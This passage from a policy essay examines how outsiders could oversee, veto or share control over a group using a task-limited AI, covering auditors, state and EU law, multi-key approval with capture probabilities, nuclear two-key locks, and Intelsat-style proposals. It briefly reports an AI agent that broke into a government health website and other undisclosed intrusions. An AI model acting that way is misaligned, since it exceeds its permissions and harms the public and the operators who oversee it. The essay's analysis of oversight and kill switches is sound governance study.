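
Two other gaps matter more if the group works inside the company. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-use models, but the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. The people who wrote the rules could also train a new model without those rules.

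Rules that keep a model obedient don't fill these gaps. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the shutdown rule the right one for a machine, but point out that it doesn't settle who controls the switch and decides to use it. A model that followed all four rules would be close to an ideal task-limited AI, but it would be as useful to a group with bad intentions as to one with good intentions.

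A more promising use of AI would be to have a separate model read the whole record of tasks and report suspicious combinations to someone outside the company. The model wouldn't tire, and it could keep up with the work. But if the company trained the model, it would in effect be choosing its own overseer, so outsiders would have to train the model or at least test it.

### Checks outside the organisation

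The external checks in place in 2026 give outsiders much more ability to observe the work than to stop it. The table shows what each check, other than public pressure, would let someone halt.

| Check | What someone could halt with it | Main gap for a decisive sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, promised in September 2026 | Nothing | They can only question, warn or publish |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Auditors report to the company's own board |
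| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines | It requires reports, not permission |
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | Purely internal use may fall outside it |
| Courts | Unlawful acts | Someone must know about the act and have the right to sue |
| Legislatures | Almost anything within the country | They must know, agree and pass a law |

#### Evaluators and auditors

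In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees, and Altman promised the same first step at OpenAI. This access might let an outsider see an entire sequence of tasks, which few other checks would, but the evaluators could still only report what they saw.

Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan lacks three features of bank supervision. Bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

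This may change, because a laboratory could give its evaluators the power to stop work by contract. The contract would have to specify which actions they could halt, such as training above a stated amount of computing. To constrain a directing group, it would also need to cover private use of the AI. Otherwise the evaluators could block a product launch but could not stop ten people from using the AI privately to complete their five tasks.

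The White House accord is weaker. Görgen describes it as a "morally binding" commitment signed by executives and President Trump. Companies agree to strengthen internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which according to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is each company's board. No public authority receives the reports. The speaker of the House of Representatives spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement but didn't say what they were.

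An audit that reports only to the board can help a well-meaning board discover what its executives are doing, but it does nothing if board members belong to the directing group. Görgen also quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argues that the companies gained authority to police themselves just after failing to contain their own agents.

AI companies might check one another more seriously than auditors they hire would. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. The banks had a strong reason to be strict, since one bank's failure could start a run on the others. AI companies would also suffer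 if a rival caused a catastrophe, and even more if a rival became dominant. But they all want to keep governments out of their business, so they might be strict about one member's dangerous plots and lenient about habits they all share.

#### State and European law

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required large developers to undergo an annual independent audit and to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025 has neither requirement. Developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those summaries might give officials an early sign of private use, but they use the same narrow definition of catastrophic risk that applies to whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1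 million per violation, which is trivial for companies with billions in revenue. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Even a strict audit law would add another reviewer without necessarily giving them the power to refuse. To pass the test, a state would have to bar developers from proceeding without an approved audit, and audit what a company does with its AI as well as how safe the AI is.

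European officials have stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public security and to society as a whole, which is broad enough to cover some abuses of power.

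The Commission's power over the company still depends mostly on the company wanting to sell in Europe. According to the act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used only inside a company, if it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. A group working through the six-step example would probably affect those rights when it switched off a European chip. By then the Commission's remedies would have little effect, because a recall doesn't take an AI away from its maker in California.

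#### Courts and legislatures

Courts can stop even a president during a war. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the US government to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the Korean War made this necessary. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he gave the mills back. The case met almost every condition of the test. The order was public, the mill owners knew what had happened and had the right to sue, and Truman obeyed the ruling.

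A court might have none of these advantages against a directing group. The people the group affects may not learn what it is doing, a company in another country may have no standing to sue, and much of the work may be legal. Fifty-five days would also be long enough for the AI to finish 27 tasks at the pace in the earlier illustration. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but only after somebody has brought a case.

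Legislatures have the widest powers, since they can ban an activity, summon executives to testify, or cut off money without waiting for a crime. But they are slow and depend on others for technical knowledge. Görgen reports that Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before the White House accord. Legislators need that kind of advice, and companies may offer it sincerely, but a legislature that relies on it may never hear which rules the companies would rather avoid.

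### When a government gives the orders

If the directing group is a government, many of these checks disappear or become part of the group. Görgen reports that Trump intends the Justice Department and the FBI to handle any regulatory issues. Both answer to the president, so they could restrain a company far more easily than they could restrain a White House that was directing the sequence.

Officials whose job is to investigate their own government are vulnerable in the same way. Every large American department has an inspector general, and federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays the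 supervisor's pension. The president, who fired the inspectors general, heads the government they were meant to investigate.

Secrecy then separates the people who know about a programme from the people who can object to it. The American government began collecting telephone records in bulk in 2001, and from 2006 a court that sits in secret approved the collection. The court could refuse, and members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme. In 2009 a judge on that court found that the National Security Agency had repeatedly misdescribed how it searched the records. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of the committees, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules barred him from explaining why. The contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the public in a 2013 leak. In 2015 an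 appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended it in that form.

The programme had more oversight than most proposals for AI would provide. The checks eventually worked, but only after more than a decade and only because somebody broke the rules. A decisive sequence of AI tasks might be finished in much less time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that governments keep a record of every military or intelligence programme that uses the most advanced AI, and that the record's existence never be secret, even if its contents are. Legislatures could demand this as a condition of funding. Revealing that a programme exists can sometimes inform an enemy, as a defence ministry would point out. But the six-step example would involve a treaty and millions of chips, so its existence could hardly stay secret anyway. The ministry would mainly want to hide the programme's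 purpose, which a committee could learn in a closed session.

Foreigners have no seat on such a committee, but their own governments may be able to inspect what the directing government is doing, if it agrees. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their mutual distrust, agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Each guarded the other, as in Hurwicz's circle with two guards. This worked because each had something the other wanted to restrain, whereas a government far ahead of everyone else in AI would have no rival whose AI it needed to restrain.

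### Rules proposed in advance, and objections to them

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, whose study describes how a few people might use AI to seize a country, also propose rules to prevent it. Developers would design AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build secret loyalties into AI. Independent teams would test whether the systems obeyed these rules and check training data and code for hidden loyalties. Companies would secure their models even against their own senior executives, so that a chief executive couldn't quietly obtain an unrestricted version. They would also tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power.

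Governments would write these duties into contracts and laws and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI projects into a single national one unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers.

Several of these rules are useful against a directing group with a task-limited AI. Security rules that bind executives would force the group to recruit more people, and reports on computing power could expose undeclared work. A rule that AI must follow the law is less useful because it would not stop a sequence of legal tasks. The study focuses on coups within a country, so it is less useful for people dominated by a foreign group that doesn't overthrow anyone.

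Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. They reply that one person can't remove all of them alone, that good arguments and efficient design make others harder to remove, and that some leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. The last reply is plausible, since safeguards can matter before anyone tests them. It applies less well to a group that believes it is preventing extinction and sees the safeguards as obstacles.

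Another objection to oversight in general is that an overseer who sees the whole sequence also knows where the data centres are and how the off-switch is designed, and could leak or sell that information. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing only that a decision exists, who made it and what came of it, and leaving the evidence with the supervisor. They admit that even a public chart of who can stop what would show an attacker whom to threaten.

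Secrecy is a better reason to limit what the public sees than to let companies decide what overseers see. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, and days later published a list of incidents that omitted the case. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found other intrusions into American government websites that OpenAI had not noticed. An overseer who relied on the company's own reports would have missed both the Medicare case and these intrusions.

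Capture, in which overseers come to serve those they oversee, is harder to prevent. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do some of the safety checks on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying AI supervisors from a common fund, giving them fixed terms, and making them wait before taking a job at a laboratory. Even so, most people who can understand the most advanced systems have worked for the companies or will want to. An ambitious leader could also bring about capture by campaigning for strong supervision of AI companies and then appointing allies as the supervisors. Spreading the appointments among several bodies would make this harder, though a party that controlled all of them could still do it.

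Overseers can also fail without anyone capturing them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who halts a safe project faces angry complaints the next day, while one who lets a dangerous project continue may hear nothing until it is too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. They accept that the body reviewing the supervisor would need a reviewer of its own, and that this chain has no end.

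Bensinger's complaint about delay is the strongest objection for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is close. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They also suggest that binding stops take effect only once enough laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign don't fall behind the others.

Such stops are easier with an AI that does bounded tasks. The overseer only has to withhold the next task, whereas halting an AI that pursues a long-term goal means interrupting it, perhaps while it tries to continue. The group can prepare instructions during the review, so it loses little if the review is quick. This works only if the group can't start a task without the overseer's consent. None of the promises made in September 2026 gave anyone outside the companies the power to withhold that consent.

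## Whether control of the sequence can be shared

Control of the sequence is shared when no single person or body can start, continue or use it alone. A keyholder has to agree before the directing group can start, whereas an overseer has to act to stop it. The group therefore has to wait if a keyholder falls ill, but it carries on if an overseer falls ill, takes a bribe or is afraid of looking foolish. A group that wanted to misuse its AI would have to win over the keyholders, whereas under oversight it only has to escape notice.

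This consent is narrower than the kind Locke wrote about. Seven officials with keys can protect the public from one rogue official, but the public hasn't consented to anything unless it had some part in choosing them.

### Approval by several keyholders

Suppose the off-switch in the earlier example obeys a command only if at least four of seven people have signed it with their own digital keys. This is a four-of-seven threshold or, in general, *k* of *n*. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any *k* shares recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For *k* = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing about the secret.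 Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. Newer methods let each holder contribute part of a signature without anyone assembling the whole key, so nobody gets a chance to copy it.

Raising *k*, the number of approvals required, makes a bad step less likely to pass but a good step more likely to be blocked. Suppose each of the seven people has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, meaning that they will approve whatever the group asks, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a good step. If these events are independent, the chance that at least *k* of the *n* people are captured is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. A good step fails if more than *n* − *k* people refuse it, and the same formula gives that chance if the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1.

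| Keys needed, of seven | Captured keyholders can misuse the switch | A good step fails | A good 20-step plan gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | Almost never | Almost always |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 59% |
| 7 | Almost never | 52% | Almost never |

If one key is enough, the unilateralist's curse returns, because the worst of the seven keyholders can act alone. If all seven are needed, the most timid can block any action. Requiring four of seven reduces both risks, because four people have to fail in the same way at the same time. If each person independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that a particular four fail and the other three don't is 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.00007, and there are 35 possible sets of four.

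The last column assumes that a single failed step ends the plan. If four of seven keyholders must approve each step, the chance of completing 20 steps is about 0.9973²⁰, or 95 per cent. If all seven must approve, it is about 4 in 10 million. The group could resubmit failed steps, which would allow many good plans to finish but also give bad ones more chances. If honest keyholders each have a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad step by mistake, and judge it afresh each time, the chance that at least four of seven approve it is only 0.3 per cent on the first attempt, but about 24 per cent over 100 attempts.

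All these figures assume that the seven keyholders decide independently, and that independence is easy to lose. Suppose one president appoints four of the seven and can dismiss them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the president would abuse the switch, and the appointees do as they are told, the risk of misuse is at least 10 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. Relying on the same information can also undermine independence. If all seven rely on a briefing that the directing group wrote, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it deceives them all, a harmful step has roughly a 5 per cent chance of going ahead. Requiring more keys would do little to reduce that risk, because the briefing would deceive all the keyholders at once.

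The arrangement also weakens over time, because the group could use a ten-year halt to befriend keyholders. If each keyholder's chance of capture rises from 10 to 30 per cent over that period, the chance that at least four of the seven are captured rises from 0.3 to about 13 per cent. Fixed terms and staggered replacements would help, provided the group doesn't choose the replacements.

### What the keyholders have to approve

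The calculation overstates how much protection the keyholders provide if they vote on one task at a time. It assumes that a keyholder will usually refuse a bad step, but each task can look harmless by itself. All seven could approve every task without ever voting on whether one group should be able to switch off the world's AI chips.

They therefore need to vote on the plan before the first task. The plan would state the purpose, the tasks and their order, who receives each result, the conditions for using it, and an end date. The group would need their further approval for any task the plan doesn't list. The AI's results could stay encrypted until enough keyholders release them, which is most useful for results such as the map of data centres. A command to use the off-switch would need separate approval and would name the target, the reason and the duration.

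Different decisions also call for different thresholds. The following is one possible design for seven keyholders:

| Decision | Keys needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or extend the plan | 5 | Rare, and hard to undo |
| Change the tasks or their order | 5 | Could change the purpose |
| Release a result to the group | 4 | Frequent, with costs if wrong either way |
| Switch off a named target | 5 | Uses force against outsiders |
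| Pause the work for three days | 1 | Cheap and easy to reverse |
| Continue a pause | 4 | Delay becomes costly |

A high voting threshold is workable if the group rarely has to meet it. If each approval takes five of seven votes, a good plan that needs five approvals gets all of them about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if it needs 20. But if one person can pause the work, needless pauses will be common, so each has to be short, and nobody should be able to repeat one for the same reason without a colleague's support.

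Keys also have to control something that the group can't bypass. Engineers could encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that nobody can run it without enough keys. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an operator with physical access might copy them then. Engineers could also build the AI to reject instructions without the right signatures, but this doesn't help if somebody can retrain it. Using both methods is safer than using either alone, and the keyholders' own engineers would have to test the combination.

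### Two keys for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of physical locks on great power. Under the US Air Force's two-person concept, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a missile, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, too far apart for one person to reach both, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. For the Minuteman missile, the two officers' action counts as only one vote. The missiles launch at once only if a second control centre also votes. If just one centre votes, a timer runs first and the other centres can cancel the launch. The timer lets one crew launch if an attack has destroyed the other centres, but prevents it from doing so instantly.

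Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons, and a crew can't arm the weapon without the code. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some places guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Some later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

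A lock works only if its owners are willing to use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had kept the Minuteman launch codes at eight zeros until 1977 because commanders worried that a real code would cause delay. The Air Force denied this. A directing group that believes it is racing to prevent extinction would have at least as strong a motive to make its locks quick to open.

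These devices protect against thieves and rogue officers but do not divide the authority to use the weapons. The American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers only confirm that the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. An AI company could copy all these locks and still let its chief executive decide alone.

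Britain and the United States came closer to sharing the decision. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, and there is little sign that it seriously considered refusing. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. By then the United States could build bombs without British scientists, and members of Congress had been angry to learn of the secret promise.

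From 1959 to 1963 Britain also hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer held the key that launched a missile and an American officer the key that armed its warhead, so either government could prevent a launch. But the United States had many other missiles. Sharing control of one copy of an AI would likewise do little to constrain the directing group if it kept a second copy elsewhere.

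### The Baruch Plan and the dispute over the veto

In 1946 governments discussed a much more ambitious kind of sharing. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the American government, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It argued that inspectors alone would not be enough. An organisation that only policed other people's work would struggle to recruit good scientists, and wouldn't know what to look for unless it did advanced research itself.

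Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. He also said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so a permanent member of the Security Council could not block its own punishment. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and adding controls later, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

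Baruch rightly argued that rules don't bind a country that can veto action against itself. But the Soviet government had reason to fear that the United States could count on most of the votes, so that a majority decision would in effect be an American one. In the terms of the calculation, the votes were not independent. Acheson and other critics of the clause also objected that punishing a great power might mean war, and no voting rule can make such punishment safe or certain.

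The two governments disagreed about a veto over enforcement. A veto over starting something dangerous is much easier to accept, because at worst it prevents a step that might have been useful. A keyholder should probably not be able to block a decision to switch off a company in their own country, but a powerful country may refuse to join on those terms.

Chips, unlike uranium, offer a way around part of the difficulty. If a metered chip works only while the keyholders jointly renew its permit, nobody has to vote to punish a cheat, because the permit lapses unless enough keyholders agree to renew it, and the cheat can't renew it alone. A country that can make its own chips could still escape. The power to refuse renewal would still be domination, although it is safer with seven people from different countries than with the directing group.

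The order of concessions would again cause trouble. A company or government with the best AI would want to keep control until the system works, while everyone else would want it to give up control first. As a compromise, the leader could hand over its keys in stages, each matched to an inspection or a shipment of metered chips.

### Proposals for sharing control of AI

#### A national project with a safety board

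In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make an AGI project under the US government's direct control less dangerous, without arguing for such a project. Her main check is a civilian board of technical experts, empowered by an act of Congress to approve or forbid the riskiest steps. The technical teams would have to show the board that a step is safe before the project starts a large training run, moves to the next stage of training, uses a new model internally or gives it new permissions. Approval would need a supermajority of the board.

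She would make it easier to stop a training run than to start one. The president could order a halt alone. Any member of the technical staff could also have a run halted at once through a designated contact, but increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. She accepts some risk that someone will use the pause for sabotage, because a hesitant employee could be the first to notice a disaster.

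The board would have little control over what the project does with a safe AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses to other officials, partly because a board with wider powers would itself concentrate power. She acknowledges that the line between safety and strategy is unclear. For example, the board could check whether an AI invents facts in its forecasts, but could not easily judge whether rivals would panic on learning that the government relied on those forecasts. She considers the danger of concentrated power serious but outside her subject.

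In the six-step example, her board could stop an unsafe AI from designing the meter but would have no vote on whether the president should control the off-switch. A better division would leave safety to the experts and give a separate group of keyholders, with broader political backing, a vote on the plan and on how its results are used.

Appointments are another weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates its members, of whom there are up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. A simple majority could therefore consist entirely of the president's party, whereas a four-of-five rule would require at least one vote from outside it. She also compares her board to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding rules for reactors. President Trump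 dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said he was given no cause. Members whom the president can dismiss at will are much less able to judge independently, whatever majority the law requires.

#### Forethought's Intelsat model

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as evidence that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share control. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States had about 60 per cent at first and was guaranteed more than half. But 14 kinds of important decision also required 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, so the Americans needed some European support.

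Intelsat's founders also planned for deadlock. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra share of votes required for some decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice most decisions were unanimous. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

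The Americans accepted this because they cared most about the early choices and expected others to catch up. Forethought notes that the bargain may be less attractive with AGI if the American lead grows. A sufficiently capable AI might also let a party escape the agreement by force, which satellites could not.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note marked as work in progress, bases a proposal on this history. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI inside it. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would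 need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent, giving the nine 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. Companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left out their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The six-of-nine rule would then be the only check left, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits it.

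Even if the treaty included that rule, its value would depend on how freely the allies could refuse. To misuse the AI, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, it would get that support about 0.04 per cent of the time. If American pressure raised each founder's chance of agreeing to 50 per cent, the United States would succeed 36 per cent of the time. Five of the nine founders already share intelligence closely, so they might also believe the same mistaken report.

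The listed major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, limiting what its designers may build into its character, and enforcing the treaty. They do not include choosing tasks for a model that the members have already agreed to deploy. An American majority could therefore probably set the first five tasks in the example without any ally's consent. Using the off-switch might count as enforcement, and would then need the other members' support. But the others would have at most 48 per cent of the votes, so the United States could also block any enforcement against itself, a protection the Soviet Union wanted for itself in 1946.

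Forethought's physical safeguards go further than its voting rules and are meant to work even if the United States seizes the project. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. It makes sense to require six founders to decrypt the weights but only one to stop the work. However, if each founder independently had a 10 per cent chance of stopping the work needlessly, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did, so the project needs a procedure for restarting the data centres.

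Remote kill switches also conflict with protection against hackers. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the project's data centres off from outside networks to keep hackers out, and notes that this rules out remote shutdown. Foreign leaders would then need their own staff inside the building, or a system that stops unless somebody regularly brings in new keys. The host government could expel the staff, but would find it harder to keep the machines running without the keys.

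The project would also create much of the power it is meant to share. Forethought wants it to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought advised against merging AI projects unless other dangers required it. Rival projects can check one another in a way that nine keyholders in one project can't, though they may also race each other. The 2026 note lists abuse of power as one disadvantage of an international project compared with regulated private companies, and supports the project only tentatively.

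#### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common alternative model. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan for large shared computing centres as a "CERN for AI". Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

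Those rules suit physics because discovering a particle gives nobody power over others. They also suit some AI work. A shared laboratory could study how to detect deception in AI systems, or design a tamper-evident chip meter, and publish everything. Publishing would stop any one group from keeping the results to itself, though it would also help anyone trying to defeat the meter. The laboratory could not safely publish a list of unrepaired software flaws, or the weights of a model able to find them, so it would have to decide who may use them, and CERN offers little guidance on that.

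Equal votes would also discourage the country with the most to contribute from joining. In the 1960s the United States avoided negotiating Intelsat through the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. A CERN for AI is therefore more likely to attract countries that are behind, and it could improve their bargaining position even without controlling the leading projects. Forethought similarly suggests that democracies outside the United States form a coalition before negotiating with it.

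#### Joint governance by democracies

Amodei's offer to share control with the right combination of governments could mean several things. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he mentioned oversight and joint governance but wasn't sure about "handing over". Under oversight, Anthropic would keep directing its AI while governments watched. Under joint governance, governments might have to consent to each major use, and after a handover they would direct the AI themselves. Amodei did not say which decisions would need their agreement, so his remark is more a general direction than a proposal.

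He was more specific about stopping AI. He thought a kill switch "could be a good idea" but opposed a complete ban, because people would lose medical cures and other countries would build the technology anyway. He also compared Anthropic's promised independent evaluators to a food inspector, but in many countries a food inspector can close a kitchen, while the evaluators can only report what they find. The comparison would be much closer if the evaluators or a public body held one of the keys to Anthropic's most capable model.

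Obsolete objects that Amodei shows no sign of accepting full subordination to any combination of governments. Lovely asks readers to imagine a businessman who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The criticism is fair, but instead of complete subordination, the company and the governments could check each other if neither could act alone. This would work only if the governments secured their veto before the company became too powerful to need their agreement.

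### Deadlock and delay

Shared control can fail when the keyholders can't agree, and the harm depends on what happens by default. Suppose a ten-year halt must be renewed every two years by five of seven keyholders. Any three can end it by refusing to renew. If the halt instead continues until five vote to end it, any three can prolong it indefinitely. Each default favors a different minority, so the keyholders should choose one at the beginning, before they know which minority they will be in.

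Intelsat's falling threshold is a useful remedy for reversible decisions, such as paying for another round of safety tests. For irreversible decisions, a group that needed five keys on the first day but only three on the sixtieth would have an incentive to present a bad plan and wait for the threshold to fall.

A more serious objection is that shared control may be too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI improves in weeks and a committee of governments meets every quarter, the committee will usually be approving steps that have already been taken.

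Thresholds help here as well, because the group doesn't have to wait for the slowest person. Suppose seven keyholders each take an average of five days to reply, and the chance of a reply on any given day doesn't depend on how long the group has already waited. The fourth reply arrives after about 3.8 days on average, and the seventh after about 13. Over 20 steps, the group waits roughly 76 days under a four-of-seven rule and 259 under a seven-of-seven rule. Approving several steps together as part of the plan shortens the delay further.

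The keyholders could decide in advance what counts as an emergency, as stock exchanges do when they set the fall in prices that will halt trading. In an emergency, two of the seven might be enough to shut down one dangerous training run for three days, after which five would have to confirm the shutdown. There is about a 15 per cent chance that at least two of the seven are captured and could abuse this power, but the three-day limit would keep the damage small.

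### Leaks and borrowed expertise

A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone might be a reason not to have one. The leaks from Los Alamos give this concern some support. Klaus Fuchs joined the laboratory with a group of British scientists in 1944 and passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, also gave the Soviets secrets, so excluding the British would not have prevented every leak.

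Control can be shared without sharing every secret. A share of a key reveals nothing about the AI's weights, and a keyholder can judge whether to switch off a data centre without knowing how the switch works. The plan is harder to protect, because keyholders have to understand it and will want advisers. This is a reason to have perhaps seven keyholders with small staffs rather than seventy. Forethought's founding members would have an advantage here, since five of them have long experience of sharing secret intelligence.

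Keyholders who understand too little are as dangerous as those who reveal too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect any supervisor to depend on the laboratory for access and for help interpreting the evidence. The directing group could then get its way by writing persuasive explanations, without gaining control of any keyholder. An AI adviser would help only if someone other than the directing group had built it. Rosenbacke and colleagues include the legal principle that one witness is no witness among the old rules they list for checking power, and apply it to one AI model checking another of the same kind.

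They also cite NASA's practice of having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software whose failure could kill astronauts. Keyholders could copy this by paying for technical staff from a fund that the group doesn't control, and by giving at least two of the seven entirely separate sources of advice. These experts would need real research to do, or the best of them would leave, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report argued about atomic energy. The cost would be large for a regulator but small compared with the cost of training the most advanced AI.

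### Countries without a key

Forethought concedes that its proposed founding group of nine countries, which have about 9 per cent of the world's people, is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The project would reserve some equity for every other country in good standing, meaning one that doesn't train very large models without permission or attack a member. These countries would also get access to some AI services and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

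Countries receiving the reserved equity would have almost no say. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board. Even if the reserved equity counted towards that, and every country were in good standing, India would receive only about 0.9 per cent. The members would also decide which countries are in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose its AI-related trade.

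This creates a dependence that the calculation of capture leaves out. Nine governments may stop one another from cheating within the alliance and still agree to exploit everyone outside it. Their interests coincide when the victim is an outsider, so their votes are no longer independent. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked Critch who would control the machinery of a shared enforcement system. Here, most of the world would have no control over it.

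The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to Amodei's ideas for international governance, argues that other countries are unlikely to cooperate fully with rules that rich countries designed without them. It adds that democracies weaken their claim to write rules for other countries when they exclude those countries from the process. A halt needs those countries' cooperation because some of them will host data centres.

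Defenders of a small coalition can argue that a universal body might never agree on anything, and that the realistic alternative to a coalition may be one government with no outside check. Forethought makes roughly this argument, and also worries that concessions to authoritarian governments would make the project worse. The argument is a good reason to begin with a few countries, but it doesn't justify giving them sole control over force against the rest. The coalition could run its own project with its own keys and still require at least one key from a non-member before using the off-switch against any country outside the coalition.

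### When sharing looks workable

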